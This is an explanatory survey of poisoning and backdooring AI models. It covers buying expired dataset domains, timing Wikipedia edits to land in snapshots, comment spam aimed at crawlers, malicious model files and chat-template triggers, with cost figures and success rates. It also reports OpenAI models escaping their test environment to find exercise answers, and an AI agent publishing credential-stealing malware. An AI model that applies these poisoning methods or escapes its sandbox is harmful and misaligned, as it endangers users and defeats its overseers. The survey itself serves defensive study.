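| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 | 15 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 | 7 |

Older lists have a larger share of their images on expired domains, but the newer ones are so long that a tiny share still comes to hundreds of thousands of images. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for under $1,000.

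The attack affects only people who download the pictures after the attacker has bought the domains. To see whether people were still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The attacker can't change the captions, so has to buy pictures whose captions already suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues tested whether this was enough by training a model on their own copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total) replaced. The model misclassified a picture of their choice in 60% of cases. A second attack, which made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent, worked more than 90% of the time. Neither attack used a trigger, so both were targeted poisoning rather than backdoors. But Huang and colleagues planted almost perfect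 backdoors in the same kind of model by poisoning 0.01% of the training pairs, a share that an attacker could have bought for $60.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train models on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia. If a bad edit is live when the snapshot program reaches the article, it stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for an attack in which someone deliberately times an edit to be captured this way.

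English Wikipedia starts a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. The program works through the articles in a fixed order, at a steady speed, and takes nearly a day. Suppose that the last snapshot started at time s₀ and reached a certain article at time s. If the next one starts at t₀, it should reach the same article at about

t₀ + (s − s₀).

This prediction was usually right to within half an hour. Carlini and colleagues combined the prediction error with 18 months of records of how long volunteers took to undo edits, and estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the snapshot. For 35 other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets because their snapshots run more predictably.

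These estimates come from past records because the researchers edited nothing, and they don't account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing or its power to block people. At a 6.5% success rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles would have to make about 3,800 edits in roughly a day, which somebody would surely notice. The attacker could improve the odds by repeating an edit each time a volunteer undid it, or by choosing articles that few people watch.

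### What the maintainers changed

The standard remedy for split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code, so a developer can discard any downloaded image whose hash doesn't match the one on the dataset's list. The maintainers of six of the datasets added image hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

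Adoption of hashes has been patchy since the warning. Three datasets released in 2023 had none. Publishing hashes also does little if nobody checks them. PubFig and another old face dataset already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

Developers also have a reason to leave the hash check off. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had probably just resized or compressed many of the others. A strict check would discard more than half of the pictures still available, nearly all of them harmless.

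A maintainer can avoid the problem by storing the pictures, as *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does for a collection without copyright restrictions. Storage costs and copyright make this difficult for most web pictures. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), the maintainers of CommonPool, a successor to LAION's largest dataset, again released a list of addresses.

Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness in Wikipedia's snapshots. Carlini and colleagues proposed adding articles to the snapshot in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers took about two and a half hours on average to catch vandalism, so about 90% of articles would be safe from an attacker who edited each one once. A more thorough remedy is to hold the snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections trusted editors make in that time.

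### Comments on other people's web pages

Both of those attacks rely on knowing where a dataset's contents come from. Most pretraining text comes from broad crawls of the web, and an outsider can't tell which pages a crawler will visit or which ones a developer will keep. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who uses a program to post comments on as many pages as possible. They estimated the chance that an attempt on a random page leads to a poisoned training document as

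0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

The first number is the share of pages with comments in a sample of about 182,000 from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers start from. The second is the share of planted comments that remained after software extracted the text from the page. The third is the share of those pages that passed the filters for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Rules about length, repetition and similar properties let through 28.8% of pages, a language filter let through 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier let through 47.1% of the pages that were left.

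Removing duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because each comment was on a different page. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones, so most of the loss came from filters rejecting the page as a whole.

At 0.13%, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor at every model size. If the crawler visited every page the attacker used, an attacker who tried only pages with comments would need to post on about 6,300, which a program could do.

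But these comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments and would have to post over 200,000 on suitable pages. Nobody has tested which of these estimates is more accurate.

An attacker who gets poison into a dataset may still have little effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poison amounting to 0.001% of the tokens raised its preference for the favoured company by 11.2 percentage points. After ordinary fine-tuning, the difference was 2.3 points. The poison created a general bias with no trigger, so this result is weak evidence about whether a backdoor would fade as much.

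Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In the same study, rewriting removed the poison meant to make a model produce nonsense, but kept about two thirds of the false claims. The planted gibberish that works so well in experiments may therefore be among the easiest kinds of poison to remove. A rule stated in ordinary prose, like the ones Hu and colleagues used to backdoor a command-line agent, would probably be more likely to survive rewriting.

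The researchers swapped comments in saved pages and tried automated posting on their own copy of WordPress, the most common platform, with its default settings. They didn't post anything on real websites, where spam filters and moderators would stop some comments. The filtering figures come from one open pipeline, and the companies with the largest models don't publish their pipelines.

### Deliberately bad text in a real web archive

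Some website owners who object to AI training already feed crawlers bad text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of three such sites through Common Crawl. One, Poison Fountain, generates fluent text and code with deliberate errors. The other two are "tarpits", endless mazes of nonsense pages meant to waste a crawler's time.

From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from the three sites. That is more than 250, but the documents had no common trigger or target behaviour, only 14 came from Poison Fountain, and they had not been through a developer's filters. The researchers also searched FineWeb, a public training dataset, for material from two 2025 crawls. Those crawls had captured 36 pages of one tarpit, but the researchers found only one page in FineWeb.

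Filters varied widely in how much they let through. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the published filters of several datasets and ran newly generated Poison Fountain output through them. One kept 50.8% of the text, FineWeb's kept 13.0%, and the strictest kept 0.1%, though it also kept only 0.2% of ordinary web pages. The filters for a well-known code dataset passed 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, although about two thirds of the Poison Fountain programs in a hand-checked sample contained errors.

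These filters mostly check a text's form. When the researchers rebuilt one of the tarpits without the full stop at the end of each paragraph, the share of pages passing FineWeb's filters fell from 91.9% to 16.4%. In their tests, poisoned examples from three published attacks passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the clean originals. As with a public backdoor scanner, an attacker can keep adjusting the text until it passes.

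Removing duplicates works against attackers who reuse pages. One tarpit reused a small set of pages, so its 179 captures contained only 55 different documents. The other two sites generated new text for each address or request, and only 16 of their 525 captures were duplicates.

### Downloading a model

An attacker who publishes a whole model doesn't have to get past any of these filters. In 2017, Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of trained image models. It was a wiki page listing 39 models, with links to descriptions that gave a download address and, ideally, a hash. An attacker could have edited the wiki to point to a tampered model with a matching hash, or broken into a server that stored the weights.

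The official download program checked hashes, but 22 of the linked descriptions didn't have one. For one popular model, Network in Network, the listed hash didn't match the file. The description had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected that the author had updated the model and forgotten to change the hash, but a tampered file would have looked the same to users.

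Hugging Face, today's largest hub, hosts millions of models. Much of the security research on it concerns pickle, a Python file format that can run code when someone loads the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025, and 21% offered their models only in that format. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 9.3% of about 10,000 similarly popular repositories, but it counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures therefore suggest that new publishers are moving away from pickle, but not that the old files are gone.

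The main alternative, safetensors, stores only the weights and can't run code on loading. People who still need pickle files can use a restricted loader, which allows only certain operations, or a scanner, which looks for suspicious ones. Both interfere with ordinary work. Kellas and colleagues found that PyTorch's restricted loader would reject at least one model in 15.4% of the pickle-only repositories they sampled, and that some libraries disable it so their models will load. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) likewise reports that compatibility problems keep adoption of safer loading settings low. In the *DITTO* tests, the scanner that Hugging Face uses flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, which may teach users to ignore its warnings.

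Of the five model hubs compared in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), only Hugging Face had active, documented scanning. PyTorch Hub ran whatever Python code a repository contained.

None of this would catch a backdoor in the weights, because such a backdoor contains no code to scan for. Each of the common safeguards checks for something different, as the table shows.

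| Safeguard | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one whose hash the publisher listed | Whether that file was clean, and whether someone changed the hash as well |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key approved these exact files | Whether the key holder was honest, and anything the signature doesn't cover |
| Safetensors | Loading the weights won't run hidden code | What the weights make the model do |
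| Provenance record | What the producer states about the base model, data and training | Whether the statement is true, unless someone can check it independently |

A dishonest training company could pass all four checks by signing its own backdoored model, publishing the correct hash, using safetensors and writing a plausible history. These safeguards protect honest producers and their users from anyone who tampers with the model later.

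### Signatures and compressed copies

Some publishers now sign their models, but there seems to be no published count of how many models on Hugging Face are signed. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but the companies that run them still have to set up signature checks by hand. Signatures often cover only some of the files, such as the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates that wrap a user's input, which publishers commonly leave unsigned. Signing the whole release and checking it each time the model runs would prevent that attack, but this is rare on open hubs.

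Many people also run a file that the original developer never signed. To fit a language model on an ordinary computer, they download a quantized version, which stores the weights at lower precision and is usually made by someone who doesn't work for the developer. Quantization changes weights throughout the model, so a simple comparison with the original no longer reveals whether someone has also edited them directly.

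A user could instead repeat the quantization and see whether the result is identical. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough information to do this. The file format has no place to record the compiler and processor settings, which affect the rounding.

The problem looks fixable. For four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part. They then reproduced seven of eight files exactly. One compiler setting gave identical results on all the machines they tested and made the model only very slightly worse. An exact match would prove that whoever quantized the model hadn't tampered with it at that step. But if the original model already had a backdoor, an honest quantization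 could carry it over, and the files would still match.

### Unknown parents

Comparing weights also requires knowing which model to compare with. Of the 1.9 million Hugging Face models counted in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), 29.6% had a documented base model and 7.1% had a documented training dataset. Developers trained some of the others from scratch, so the share with an undocumented base model is unknown. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports that model producers and users both rank undocumented base models among the worst obstacles to tracing a model's history.

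One proposed solution is an AI bill of materials, a standard machine-readable list of what went into a model. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a tool from the security organisation OWASP to generate these lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models. The basic required fields were always complete, but much of the information specific to AI, such as a model's limitations and safety risks, was sparse or missing. The tool can only collect what publishers have written and doesn't check whether it is true.

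Formal standards are still at an early stage. Liu and Tsai describe a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The draft proposes recording hashes of the original weights, the quantized file and the quantization tool. These would identify the tool, but someone with a different kind of computer couldn't use them to work out how to build an equivalent tool.

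Help Net Security reports that, after the Lazarus study, Microsoft advised comparing every version of a model with its declared base before deployment and after each update. The company warns that this applies to models built in-house too, since an intruder could reach the weights through a stolen account or a storage system. An organisation that keeps its own signed copy of each version can do this fairly easily.

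### Limiting what an agent can do

Operators can also assume that some backdoors will get through and try to limit the damage. Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, restricting their outgoing network connections, and requiring a person to approve risky actions such as running commands. A backdoored agent acts with whatever permissions it has, so these limits apply even if nobody knows the trigger.

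Limits on what an agent can access work very well against some backdoors. An agent that can't connect to unknown addresses can't download the attacker's script, and one that can't read the user's passwords can't upload them. Having a person approve commands is less dependable. The agents that Pallakonda and colleagues backdoored never mentioned the upload in their replies, so the person would have to see the actual command rather than the agent's description of it. Someone who approves hundreds of commands a day may also stop reading them closely.

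Permission limits help much less when the output itself is harmful. A coding agent must be able to write code, and a backdoor that makes it write subtly flawed code needs no other permission. The isolated environment protects the machine where the agent works, but not the customers who later run the program. Similarly, a backdoor in the traffic-sign classifier needs only the classifier's normal permission to report to the car which sign it has identified.

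## What has been reported outside the laboratory

Criminals have uploaded malicious files to model hubs, and intruders have broken into companies and tools that AI developers rely on. In most reported cases the attacker wanted to take over a computer or steal passwords, and nothing suggests that anyone changed what a model had learned. The incident closest to a real backdoor attack, from November 2026, involved a trigger in a text template that comes with a model, not in the model's weights.

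### Malicious code in model files

heise online's *Hugging Face* describes models on that hub that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can send commands to the victim's computer. The security company ReversingLabs analysed the case, known as nullifAI.

In May 2026, a repository on Hugging Face imitated Privacy Filter, a model released by OpenAI. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a script that installed a password stealer on Windows computers. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, enough to top the hub's trending list, but adds that the attacker probably inflated the count to make the repository look trustworthy. Victims also had to run the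 script, so far fewer computers may have been infected. Six more repositories, most of them named after popular open models, contained a similar script.

Some of these "models" contain no weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company JFrog into a fake Llama model that an AI agent published on 24 November. Instead of weights, it contained a program for stealing credentials. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had uploaded it and leaked the agent's keys. Five hours later, the same account published another model without weights, and Hugging Face's checks raised no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

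An earlier JFrog study, cited in Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, found malicious code in 400 of more than a million Hugging Face models, or at most 0.04%. The study counted conventional malicious code, so this figure should not be used to estimate how many models have backdoors. Anyone who uploads a repository could also tamper with the model's weights, but none of these reports mentions a model whose predictions had changed.

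### Compromised software and infrastructure

An intruder inside a model hub could do more damage than a stranger with an account, because the hub stores models that people already trust. From 9 to 13 July 2026, an intruder had access to parts of Hugging Face's internal systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code in its data-processing pipeline. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its published software was clean.

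Hugging Face published a longer technical report on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, that report confirms that the intruder gained permission to change source code. An attacker with this permission could try to alter software that other developers use, and the training-code attack by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov starts with such a change. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes, and the company's published packages matched their expected hashes.

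The evidence that nobody altered a model is therefore fairly good, but it comes from the breached company, and noze notes that no outside investigator has confirmed it. Dubach also warns, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, that the absence of a tampered package does not mean the intruder was unable to make one.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the intruders were several OpenAI models, which escaped their test environment while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and searched for the answers. They reached five datasets of solutions to hacking exercises. The incident shows that an attacker could reach this stage of the pipeline. Because nobody was trying to plant a backdoor, it is not evidence that an attacker has used this stage to alter a model.

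In October 2026, an attacker targeted AI developers through their code editors. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes a tampered version of the extension that connects an editor to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The tampered version was available for about 11 hours on 29 October and affected at most 5,000 users of the Cursor editor. It installed a backdoor in the older sense, a hidden way into a computer, by adding the attacker's login key to the developer's machine and opening a connection back to the attacker. It also sent the names, but not the values, of settings that looked like passwords or cloud keys.

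The attacker could not have changed Claude in this way, since its weights are not on users' computers. But an attacker who could log in as a developer could tamper with any other models stored on that developer's machine, or with a company's training code if the developer had permission to change it. Cursor said that the extension lacked the rights to switch on remote login on most Mac and Windows machines, and Help Net Security reports no case of anyone altering a model.

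### Demonstrations by practitioners

Security practitioners have also planted harmful behaviour in open models to show how easily it can be done. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the security company Semgrep, fine-tuned an open model to write code with a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands. Digital Trends, citing The Register, reported that this took ten poisoned examples, less than $100 and about an hour. It also reported that larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

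Ten examples is well below the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed to plant their German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The figure is still plausible, because Paxton-Fear ran the training and could choose settings that suited the attack. But Digital Trends gives no success rate and does not mention a trigger. If the model wrote flawed code in response to every request, it would not strictly have a backdoor, and a buyer could find the problem by checking the code it wrote.

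*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* explains a different method in more detail. Its author altered only the first layer of a coding model, so that the layer's output was roughly what the original layer would have produced if the developer's instructions had also told the model to add a script from the author's website to any web page it wrote. The model otherwise behaved like the original. The author needed only a few sample instructions to make this reliable. He or she also points out that a fraud detector altered in the same way would accept any email from the attacker's domain, with the sender's address as the trigger.

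Two companies have backdoored models that act on a user's behalf or write code. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a version of Qwen that steals credentials after an ordinary-sounding phrase. Chaos Labs suggests that a more sophisticated attacker could have the model wait until it seems to be working for an administrator. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a context-triggered backdoor that the company fine-tuned into five open coding models. AISLE sells a security product that can run on a model of the customer's choice, so it has both a commercial and a practical interest in the threat.

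These accounts have fewer controls and measurements than the academic experiments, but they come from people whose skills and budgets are closer to an ordinary attacker's. They make it hard to argue that such attacks are rare because they are expensive. They mostly leave out distribution, since the practitioners attacked models they already controlled. PoisonGPT, an older demonstration that AISLE mentions, is an exception. Its creators uploaded a model altered to output a false claim to a public hub, where it looked just like the real one.

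### A trigger in a chat template

Most chat models come with a template, a short program that combines the user's message with any instructions and earlier messages into the text the model reads. The template can add text that never appears in the chat window. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, all in GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers. The table combines Düzgün's findings with details from ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

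| | Mir2k account | timdedid account |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 2 | 3 identical copies |
| Downloads by 27 November | 1,946 | 482 |
| When the template acts | On every message, from 26 November | When the user's message contains "What is" |
| What it tells the model | Begin each answer with a command that unpacks a program hidden in the model file | Use the agent's command-line tool to download and run a script |
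| What the victim has to do | Copy the command and run it | Let the agent run commands |

The timdedid models fit the definition of a backdoor if G(x) means the output of the whole system, but the attacker did not need to train the model. The template inserts a fake system instruction and relies on the model's ordinary tendency to follow instructions. This is close to prompt injection, except that the template comes with the model and inserts the text whenever the trigger appears. Replacing the template removes the backdoor.

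The trigger is also surprisingly common. If one message in 20 contained "What is", a tester who sent 100 random messages would miss it only about 0.6% of the time. But a tester using a plain chat window might still see no harm, because the instruction calls for a command-line tool, which the model would not have there. The attack therefore depends on the circumstances e as well as the input x, and the dependence on e may have done more to hide it than the choice of phrase.

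The Mir2k models had no trigger, but their owner hid the attack by delaying it. ThreatRoundup reports that the account created its repositories on 22 November and then uploaded the two models with clean templates. The hidden program was already at the end of each file, in a part the software doesn't read when loading a model. The owner changed the templates four days later. Anyone who tested a model's answers before then would have found nothing wrong, and a user who kept the earlier version would never have seen the command. Antivirus programs and pickle-file scanners did not flag the models.

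Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November, after 2,807 downloads, according to 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木*, a report for the Hong Kong news site HK01. Nobody knows how many people the attacks harmed. One person can download a model several times, and some of the Mir2k downloads came before the change. ThreatRoundup adds that nobody recovered the program that the timdedid script was meant to deliver, or linked either account to a known group.

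Düzgün credits the security company Pillar Security with demonstrating hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, about 16 months before the scan. The company's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, which covers later tests on 18 models, argues that these attacks are easy to detect because anyone can read a template, but that few people treat templates as a security risk.

The scan cannot show how common backdoors in weights are, because Düzgün's tool looks for suspicious templates and hidden data. The tool can also rebuild a clean copy of a file, but it does not change the weights, so a backdoor like Lazarus would remain.

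### Backdoors in learned weights

As of early December 2026, none of these incidents is a confirmed case of a real adversary planting a trigger-activated backdoor in a deployed model's weights. In November, Microsoft said it had not seen attackers use Lazarus, a recently published technique, according to Help Net Security and ITPro. That statement covers only this technique and what Microsoft itself has observed.

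One user's complaint shows how hard such a case would be to confirm. Vaughan (2026), in *When the Model Turns Hostile*, recounts the complaint, dated 4 May 2026, that GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, had inserted the same disguised JavaScript into three files in two projects during a single session. Vaughan calls it the most concrete public example of a coding model producing malicious code unprompted. But it is one user's account and does not establish the cause. The model might have copied the code from something it read during the session or reproduced malware from its training data, or another program on the computer might have changed the files.

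To show there was a backdoor, an investigator would need to find a condition that reliably produced the code and check that a clean version of the model did not produce it under the same condition. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's weights or compare them with an earlier copy. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that even a reliable trigger might come from a harmless failure in the model's production.

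### Why there are so few reports

Attackers may have easier methods. A password stealer can start working as soon as the victim runs it, whereas a backdoor in the weights helps the attacker only if somebody uses the model, gives it access to something valuable and then encounters the trigger. The fake Llama repository shows that a thief may not need a working model at all. Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam leans towards this view. He told ITPro that the talk of sleeper agents "gets ahead of the evidence", though he thinks the research justifies preparation.

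If this explanation is right, attackers can be expected to keep using conventional malware for as long as it works. They can be expected to start manipulating the model's behaviour when hubs get better at blocking malicious code, or when agents have permissions worth exploiting, and to begin with simple methods. The template attacks fit this pattern well. A large check of model weights should also find few backdoors or none.

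The other explanation is that backdoors in model weights exist but nobody notices them. The confirmed attacks all involved programs or readable instructions, which investigators know how to look for, and the record would look the same if backdoors in weights were escaping detection. If so, confirmed cases should rise sharply once people start comparing weights routinely, and some of the backdoors should turn out to be years old. The first ones found should be poorly made backdoors that sometimes activate without their trigger.

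A short calculation shows how little an absence of confirmed cases can settle. Suppose that N models in use have backdoors, and that each has an independent chance d of somebody finding and confirming it. The chance of no confirmed cases is

(1 − d)ᴺ ≈ e^(−dN),

which falls below 5% only when dN is more than about 3. If d were 10%, having no cases would be good evidence against more than about 30 backdoored models. If d were 0.1%, there could easily be 3,000. Nobody has measured d, but it is probably low for weights, since so few users have a trusted original and compare against it.

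The two explanations may apply to different attackers. A thief who wants passwords quickly has little reason to edit weights. A spy with one target might have the patience to do so, and would probably avoid a public hub. Comparing a large sample of popular models with their declared originals would help show whether models on the hubs are being edited directly, but it would not reveal changes that an insider made to a model within a single company.
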